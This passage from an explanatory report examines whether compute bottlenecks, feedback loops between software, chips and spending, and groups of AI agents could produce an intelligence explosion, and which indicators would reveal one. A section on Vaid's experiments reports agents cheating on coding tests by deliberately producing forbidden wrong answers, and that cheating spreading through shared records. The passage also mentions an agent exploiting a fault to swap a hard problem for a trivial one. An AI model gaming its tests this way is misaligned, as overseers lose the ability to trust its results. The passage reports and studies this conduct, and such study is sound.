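In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to a software-only explosion. If the elasticity σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off at its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But then a constant number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so in their model a low elasticity all but rules out a singularity from software alone. A laboratory below the ceiling could still get a large one-off speedup.

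### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They compared the amount of research computing power per employee with the cost of an employee relative to that of computing power. If companies bought much more computing power per employee as it became relatively cheaper, the two must be easy to substitute for each other.

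The baseline calculation gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips of 2.58. At that value, researchers could substitute for chips so easily that chips would hardly hold back a software explosion. The other calculation gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

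The baseline calculation counts raw computing operations, while the alternative counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model, on the assumption that researchers need to test ideas at that scale. An invented example reproduces both results. Over several years, computing power becomes four times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys 36 times as much of it per researcher. Its purchases have risen much more than the price has fallen, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. But if its best model has also become 36 times as large, each full-size experiment costs nine times as much relative to wages, and the company still buys the same number per researcher. This implies that it has no substitute for these experiments, so the elasticity is zero.

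The weakest part of the data is research computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This weakens the second estimate most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

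The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold. The difference may matter less than it seems, because with equally important inputs, an elasticity of 0.89 caps research effort at roughly 325 times its starting level. That leaves room for a very large acceleration before chips become the limit, whereas an elasticity near zero would stop the loop almost at once.

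Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from tests at a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu's model includes this benefit but holds it fixed, which assumes that AI researchers are no better than people at generalising from small tests. If they were better, the same chips would yield more useful experiments, and estimates based on the history of human laboratories would overstate the bottleneck.

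### Later estimates

The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects to another assumption in such models, that a large enough workforce can fully replace a more able one. This would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. A software explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If capability stalls, people still have to do the remaining tasks, and if efficiency stalls, the fixed stock of chips can't supply enough AI labour for the tasks that AI can do.

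Tadepalli estimates that, on recent trends, capability is probably improving fast enough and efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. A software explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else in the model combined. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the possibility that experiments will run short of chips, and refers readers to Whitfill and Wu on that point. The 49% therefore assumes that substitution is not a serious problem, and a low elasticity of substitution would reduce it.

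The first detailed evidence from inside an accelerating laboratory has led to a dispute about the same two inputs. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to company data and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the test results are analysed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into the models, does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this breakdown in detail.

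Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's breakdown leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more of it, because otherwise they couldn't test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, labour must become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as productive if computing power for research also doubles. Once Tadepalli counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

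AI might still deserve some credit for those chips, since on this account the company bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the chips came from outside suppliers, so if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's doubled pace is evidence of a loop between a laboratory and its suppliers at least as much as one within the laboratory.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a laboratory's research would slow if it had fewer chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their computing power. The company in its example starts at 64%, and by Greenblatt's formula, a cut from 64% to 15% would slow software progress by about half. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Cutting research computing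 power by about three quarters would therefore seriously slow the research but not stop it. However, the formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, and the slowdown would be much greater if the true value were near zero.

### Loops that pass the threshold together

A software feedback loop that would die out by itself can still be part of a larger loop that keeps going. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a network of research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better software provides more AI researchers for chip design, and better chips run more AI researchers for software. In the model, higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these two effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

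A simplified calculation shows how AI research can speed up without the rest of the economy. The amount of AI research labour equals software efficiency times the quality of each chip times the number of chips. The calculation starts with a doubling of this labour and counts how many further doublings result through each of the three factors.

1. Software research is fully automated and has an *r* of 0.7, so software efficiency rises by 0.7 doublings.
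2. AI does only 5% of the work in chip research, so total effort there rises by 0.05 doublings. But *r* for hardware is about 5, as past estimates suggest, so chip quality rises by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 doublings.
3. Better AI earns more money, which buys enough additional chips to raise their number by 0.1 doublings.

| Channels included | Doublings that come back |
|---|---|
| Software | 0.70 |
| Software and chip quality | 0.95 |
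| Software, chip quality and number of chips | 1.05 |

The software loop alone falls well short of 1, as would either of the other two alone. Software and chip design together still fall slightly short. With all three loops, each doubling leads to slightly more than one further doubling, so growth accelerates. Burtsev's two laboratories passed the threshold in the same way, but here the combination is of different industries.

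These numbers are illustrative, but they help explain a surprising result of the model. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A small amount of automation can have a large effect where returns to research are as high as they have been in chips. The result holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

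The table doesn't show how long the acceleration would take. If a laboratory passes the threshold on software alone, it can accelerate at the pace of its own training runs. If it needs the last 0.25 from chip design or the last 0.1 from new purchases, it has to wait for other companies to design, make and install the hardware. The growth would still be explosive in the economists' sense, but it would take years, and anyone who controlled the supply of chips could interrupt it.

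### What has driven progress so far

Past growth gives some idea of how much each loop contributes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, divides the growth of AI's "effective compute" (the amount of hardware, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) into three factors. Each year, better hardware has given about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much as the year before, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these come to 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold a year.

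Each factor corresponds roughly to one of the three loops. Because the factors multiply, the logarithm of each measures its contribution to the growth. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate for algorithms, about sixfold a year, from Anson Ho and colleagues. The last column uses that estimate instead.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth if algorithms improve 3-fold | Share if algorithms improve 6-fold |
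|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 1.5 | 17% | 13% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 | 38% | 29% |
| Algorithms | 3 or 6 | 45% | 58% |

Depending on the estimate, a laboratory cut off from new chips would lose between two fifths and a little over half of its growth. To make up for the loss, its algorithms would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as before on the lower estimate, or 1.7 times as fast on the higher one. A laboratory that doubled the speed of its research and then lost its supply of new chips would progress at roughly its original rate, so it would need a larger speedup to accelerate overall.

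None of this shows how fast ability itself grows. Genewein and colleagues say that a steady exponential rise in effective compute might produce anything from linear to exponential growth in ability.

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 give algorithms a larger role. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown fourfold a year, which would have brought it to more than 10²⁷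 operations by 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than a tenth of the computation implied by that trend.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

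Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because most of a laboratory's chips are not training the models it releases. Josh You reports for Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At about $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or around a third of 1% of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and training runs that never become products.

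IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. This view favours the micro level. It is plausible, but it concerns the size of training runs, not the number of chips researchers use.

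Anthropic's figures also weaken the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates as a guide to 2026. That estimate assumes that research computing power is a fixed third of training compute, and it holds the number of full-size experiments constant. But if a company's total computing power quadruples every year while most of its models stay below 10²⁶ operations, it can probably run many more of these experiments than before.

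### Whether better algorithms needed bigger computers

The division into hardware, spending and algorithms assumes that the three are independent, but some algorithms give their full benefit only on large computers. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would miss part of that benefit.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers for a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model's network for each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who measured its benefit only after computing power had grown for years would record the fourfold gain and overestimate *r*.

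Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because AI companies are likely to compare their old and new algorithms every few months, and computing power does not grow much in that time. Once a design is in both the old and new versions, later increases in its benefit do not count as new progress.

Another of Davidson's invented examples shows how to correct the remaining error. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026, it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵, and it calculates that the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well. The new algorithms therefore seem 3.3 times as efficient. Next, it trains a smaller model with the new algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. The old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match this model, so with computing power fixed, the new algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient.

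Measured in logarithms, that correction lowers the rate of algorithmic progress by about a quarter, and *r* falls by the same proportion. An *r* of 1.5 would drop to 1.1 and still allow an explosion, but an *r* of 1.2 would drop to 0.9 and rule one out. Even a modest correction could therefore determine whether an explosion is possible if the true value is as close to the threshold as Tadepalli's results suggest. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the figures needed for this calculation.

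Anthropic's disclosure supports Davidson on this point. If training runs have grown much less than outsiders believed, larger runs can't explain much of the improvement in algorithms, at least at Anthropic.

Growing computing power may also have helped by letting people run the experiments that led to the algorithms. According to Genewein and colleagues, most gains in efficiency have come from many small changes that add up, and only a minority from breakthroughs such as the transformer. Researchers have to test each small change, along with many others that turn out to be useless. This is why Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* fell below 1 when they assumed that computing power for experiments had stopped growing. Anthropic improved its algorithms without much larger training runs, but its spending on computing roughly quadrupled every year during that time. No leading laboratory has yet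 had to work for long with a fixed stock of chips, so nobody has directly observed how far automated researchers could get with one.

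## Whether groups of AI agents can do more than their best member

Automated researchers in a laboratory would work as a group, so how far they got with a fixed stock of chips would depend partly on how well they worked together. Groups of machines also blur the line between takeoff in a single AI system and takeoff in a whole society. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to come from a new kind of society, and a data centre full of AI agents might be such a society with no people in it. That possibility matters only if agents can do things together that the best of them could not do alone.

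### A condition for collective intelligence

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, express this requirement as an inequality:

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how well agent *i* does on problem *x* alone, and *g* is how well the group of *n* agents does. *I* is the interaction structure, which covers who reads whose work and what they do with it. The group has collective intelligence if it does better than its best member. Doing better than the average member is not enough, because a group can do that by letting its best member answer.

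Adding more agents or better ones does not guarantee that a group can do more than its best member. A thousand agents that never read each other's work are still working separately, however able each one is.

Simply running more copies of a model can still help if right answers can be recognised. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent. A hundred copies then have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, which a proof checker could pick out. The group does no better than its luckiest copy on any one problem, but it solves far more problems overall than any single copy would.

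Without a checker, the group might have to vote. If each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent agents is right about 98% of the time. But when agents are wrong more often than right, voting makes the group less accurate than a single agent. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which removes much of the benefit of both checking and voting.

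### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. In the spring of 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether these agents had become collectively intelligent without anyone organising them. They added accounts that looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers.

| Task | Posts | Share with no reply from other agents | What the replies achieved |
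|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a very hard exam question | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer to 0.19% of the questions |
| Solve a school maths problem using facts scattered across several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 replies were correct |
| Read the last number and post the next one | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

On the exam questions, the society did far worse than single models. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Li and colleagues then looked only at the 35 questions that drew comments. At least one comment had the right answer for 11.4% of them, but the discussion as a whole reached it for only 8.6%. The two models alone scored 14.3% and 20.0% on the same questions. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting problem.

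Li and colleagues tested whether failed discussions still contain useful ideas by removing the explicit answers and giving the remaining comments to nine models. Three models did better with the comments, five did worse and one did the same. With only 35 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 scored 5.7 percentage points higher with the comments, but its scores in two runs without them differed by the same amount.

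The maths task shows that the agents could combine other agents' information when they tried, since 11 of the 12 attempted solutions were right. The society failed mainly because hardly any agents answered, and they had no particular reason to. A person who posted exam questions on an ordinary social network might not get many useful answers either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large population does not become collectively intelligent by itself, but it provides little evidence about agents whose job is to solve the problem.

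### Debate inside one model

A single model may already get some of the benefits of a group. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that this working often reads like an argument between several people, in which one proposes an approach, another objects, and a third suggests something else. Evans and colleagues cite these experiments.

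Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to ordinary chat models, and had another AI look for conversational behaviour in the answers. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model but was not given the reasoning training. After adjusting for length, R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3 to ask itself questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view.

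Better reasoners might argue with themselves without gaining anything from it, so the researchers also tested whether the arguing improves the reasoning. In the first test, they used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and chose one that is active when someone in a conversation expresses surprise, as with "Oh!". They strengthened or weakened this feature while a small version of R1 worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

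| Surprise feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often. In a statistical analysis, these habits accounted for about a fifth of the gain. But the doubling depends heavily on the choice of feature. When Kim and colleagues picked features at random, conversational ones beat the others by only about 4 points.

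In the second test, the researchers trained a small model by rewarding correct answers and tidy formatting, and it began to question and contradict itself although nothing rewarded this. They also prepared some models with worked examples written as dialogues and others with monologues that covered the same problems, all with correct answers. After 40 steps of further training, one type of model solved about 38% of the puzzles when prepared with dialogues and 28% when prepared with monologues. Another type reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps.

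This is reasonable evidence that simulating a debate helps a small model learn to solve simple puzzles. It does not test Li and colleagues' condition, because the voices belong to one network and nobody can measure how well the best voice would do alone. The result also supports the macro-level view less strongly than Evans and colleagues suggest. If one model can simulate a useful debate, a lone machine can have some of the advantages of a society without joining one, though it would still lack information that other agents could provide.

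### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also make each other worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

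Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of past submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests two reasons for the spread. Agents take the "accepted" label as a sign that the group tolerates cheating, and they learn how to cheat from the record, which includes the method even when the cheat was rejected.

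Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating when planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings.

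The 44% and 2% figures may exaggerate the influence of neighbours, because all agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. On a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The 94% result is stronger evidence of causation because it agrees with experiments in which Vaid changed only the contents of the record. Contagion also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

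Agents on Moltbook shared too little. Vaid's teams shared a great deal, and most of their members then did worse than they would have alone. A self-improving laboratory would need the same channels to pass on good ideas. But a million copies of a model would not provide a million independent checks, so if some agents found a way to fool the test that decides which new models are better, the trick could spread through the whole workforce before anyone noticed.

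### Teams that prove theorems

Organised teams of agents have done much better than the crowd on Moltbook. In December 2026, Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the two papers on the proof to a multi-agent system called Cogentic. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that a second system, Aletheia2, took part. Both systems ran on an internal version of Gemini 4 and had one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

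The conjecture concerns number systems that extend the whole numbers. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, but in many of these larger systems a number can have several. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often different kinds of class group should occur. For one family of number systems and any odd prime ℓ, they predicted that a class group should have, on average, exactly 2 elements whose ℓth power is the identity, the element that acts like 1 in multiplication.

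Mathematicians had proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971, but for ℓ = 5 they could not show that the average was finite. The agents proved that it is 2. Cogentic also translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The account of another proof describes the division of labour in more detail. For *Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026), a team of agents found the first complete argument in this way:

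1. One controlling agent kept the official record of what the team had proved.
2. Other agents tried different approaches in parallel and reported their evidence, along with how far it applied.
3. Separate reviewer agents checked each result before it entered the record.
4. A human author steered the work with short instructions, and the agents wrote detailed assignments for each other.

The agents then formalised the proof in Lean and had to change several steps that the computer could not verify as written. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) similarly describes agents that improved the known bounds on two mathematical constants and found new strategies for doing so.

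Unlike the agents on Moltbook, the members of these teams shared a goal and had to respond to each other, and a reliable checker decided which results to keep. Lean also provides some protection against the kind of contagion that Vaid found, because a popular but invalid argument still fails the check. But this protection depends on the quality of the software around it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one agent found a fault that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents protested and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others.

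The proofs do not show that the teams met Li and colleagues' condition. Testing that would require running the same model as a single agent, with the same amount of computing power, and comparing the results. Even if a team did better, it might be only because it can try many approaches at once. That would still be useful to a laboratory, but it would be closer to the hundred independent attempts than to a group that reasons better together.

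### DeepMind's account of superintelligent groups

Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. This avoids the weakness in Good's comparison with a single person. It also makes groups of AIs obvious candidates for superintelligence. If individual AIs stopped improving at about human level, a company could keep adding copies, and the whole organisation might become superintelligent even though each AI in it remained at about human level.

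Such a group could form in two ways. In an orchestrated group, such as a fully automated corporation, somebody designs the roles and divides the work. The members might all be copies of one model. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can speak to only a few others, but an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. In a self-organised group, agents would trade services and respond to prices, as people do in a market. Superintelligence could emerge from this economy of agents without anyone designing it.

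Groups might also improve themselves through specialisation. Suppose dividing up the work lets 80 agents do what used to take 100. The other 20 can take on new jobs, which may allow even finer specialisation. As in other self-improvement loops, the gains would level off if each round saved much less than the last.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that today's agents specialise deeply. Usually they are the same general-purpose model with different instructions, and groups of them save time mainly by working in parallel. A chemist and a lawyer each know things the other would need years to learn, while two copies of a model start with the same knowledge. Whether copies can gain much from working together is an open question that matters for the automated laboratory.

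They also name several obstacles:

- More agents need more chips, energy and money.
- Larger groups need more coordination. If every agent had to spend 0.1% of its time keeping up with each colleague, a team would achieve most at about 500 members, who would together do the work of 250. Central control can reduce this burden, but the controller may then become the bottleneck.
- Some problems consist of steps that have to follow one another, so extra workers do not help.
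- False ideas can persuade one agent after another, and a few faulty or hostile members can mislead the rest.
- Nobody has a good way to measure general ability far above the human level, so a group might learn to exploit its tests.

The last two obstacles are close to what Vaid observed, so they are not only theoretical. The first also affects a single large model. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether adding agents is a better use of computing power than building a larger model.

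### A million copies in one data centre

Suppose a laboratory runs a million copies of one model in one data centre, and together they can build a better model without human help. This would be a takeoff among machines alone, but it is less obvious whether it would be at the micro or macro level.

The first argument for calling it micro is that the agents don't direct their own work. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that the members of a real society must have their own objectives, which they could pursue even against the group's interests. They therefore treat a planner, a programmer and a reviewer that exist only to produce one piece of software as a team rather than a society, and the whole team as the smallest unit that acts independently. By this test, a million copies working on one company's assignments are also a single unit. A single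 training run can also replace all the copies at once, which is impossible in a human society or a market.

The case for calling it macro is that no copy could hold the whole project in view, and the group would progress through division of labour, criticism and shared records, much as science does. The group could also be larger than any human research community. Arguments about what one mind can do would be a poor guide to such a system, but studies of organisations and markets might be quite useful. Genewein and colleagues add that a group can have different goals from its members, so even identical copies might collectively behave in ways that nobody could predict from one of them.

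The second case is right about how the system works, but the first is more accurate about the level at which the takeoff happens. The number of programs running in a laboratory does not change where the improvement loop closes. If it closes inside the laboratory, the takeoff is at the micro level, even though it depends on collective intelligence.

The answer would change if the copies began to pursue their own goals and compete for chips, as the agents do in Hutter's virtual world. With nobody directing them, the copies would form a macro-level society, even inside one building. The answer would also change if the copies could improve only by trading with AIs at other companies, because the improvement loop would then include those AIs too.

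## How to tell at which level a takeoff is happening

A micro-level takeoff would appear first in one company's records, such as the share of its research done by AI and how much its models improve without more chips. A macro-level takeoff would appear in national statistics on output, wages and investment. Anyone can read those statistics, but outsiders see the company's records only when it shares them.

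### Inside a laboratory

The most direct sign is the share of research that AI does. At Anthropic, this had risen to 26% by August 2026. But the share is a poor measure of speed. If that 26% now took no time, and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the whole job would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is higher, about twofold. Either AI also speeds up the work people still do, or something else, such as additional chips, contributes.

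A second sign is the time between model generations, which limits how fast the loop can run. A generation should be dated from when the model starts helping to build its successor. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can use a model internally before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos for about four months, and can release several small updates to the same underlying model.

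The best test for a feedback loop within one laboratory is progress at fixed computing power, because this excludes chip suppliers' contributions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which means efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. One faster doubling could come from a single lucky discovery, but if four doublings in a row took 7, 5, 3.5 and 2.5 months while the number of research chips stayed the same, the loop would be strengthening on its own. Nobody has yet observed such a series of doublings.

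Outsiders often rely on METR's "time horizon" instead. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) lists it among public indicators and reports that it was doubling every several months in mid-2026. A shorter doubling time would show that models were improving faster, but not whether the cause was AI's own research or larger computers. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering and machine learning, so the time horizon could rise quickly even in a takeoff limited to those skills.

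### More code and more software

Counts of code are easier to collect than measures of research, but they can exaggerate progress. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) tracks 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, did double per developer, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. This suggests that the extra changes were not careless. However, developers with a target to meet can also split their work into smaller changes, which would raise the count without producing more software.

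According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

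Soto and colleagues suggest a general reason for such gaps. A 10% improvement on one task need not raise a firm's output by 10%, because the firm may have bottlenecks elsewhere. A laboratory has bottlenecks too, including the experiments that test its code. Doubling the code output at Anthropic or OpenAI would be a sign of a micro-level takeoff only if the company's models also began to improve faster.

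### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known tests for the macro level come from William Nordhaus. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), a draft of a paper published in 2021, defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate that doubles output in less than four years.

The tests rest on a model in which the economy uses labour, which grows slowly, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, as chips may in AI research. If it is above 1, computers take over more and more of production, until output depends almost entirely on capital. Unlike labour, capital is something the economy can produce more of, and each new unit is better than the last, so the growth rate keeps rising.

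In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1.25, the amount of labour is constant and capital improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, because output grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of Nordhaus's six tests every month. It leaves out two because good data are hard to get. It also leaves out the ratio of capital to output, because that ratio could rise while companies build machines and then fall once each machine produces much more.

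| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
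| Computers and software become a larger part of capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry, which would reveal unmeasured gains in computing | Negative | Not tracked |

The Stanford tracker adds other measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. In July 2026, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

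For each indicator, the lab simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It counts a reading in the top 5% of the simulations as "strong evidence" and one in the next 15% as mild. An indicator can therefore count as strong by continuing to rise at its old pace. The lab describes both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical upward trends.

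Most of the fall in American workers' share of business income, and so most of the rise in capital's share, came before language models existed. According to official figures in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), workers received 66.2% of business income in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026. Their share then fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

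In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. That share is now about 47%, counting all income that does not go to workers. Nordhaus extrapolated a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that pace the remaining 33 points would take 70 years. This puts the threshold in the 2090s, close to his original estimate of 2100, so a decade of rapid AI progress has hardly changed the forecast.

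Such a forecast assumes that no new process takes over. Nordhaus's model describes machines replacing workers in production and leaves out AI that speeds up research. A software explosion inside one laboratory could be well under way before the results of any of the six tests changed, so the tests are evidence only about the macro level.

Tests based on capital's share are better at detecting a macro-level takeoff among machines alone than one in which people remain essential. Stanford calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to machines and other capital, rather than labour, across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human work. For electronics, the share is flat or slightly falling, which is good evidence that machines cannot yet do this. But in the kind of takeoff Heylighen expects, people would remain essential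 and might keep a large share of income. The tests would then miss the takeoff, even though output was growing much faster.

### Spending on AI and gains from using it

Investment is the macro-level sign that has changed most. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That is an average of 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, a larger share than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications.

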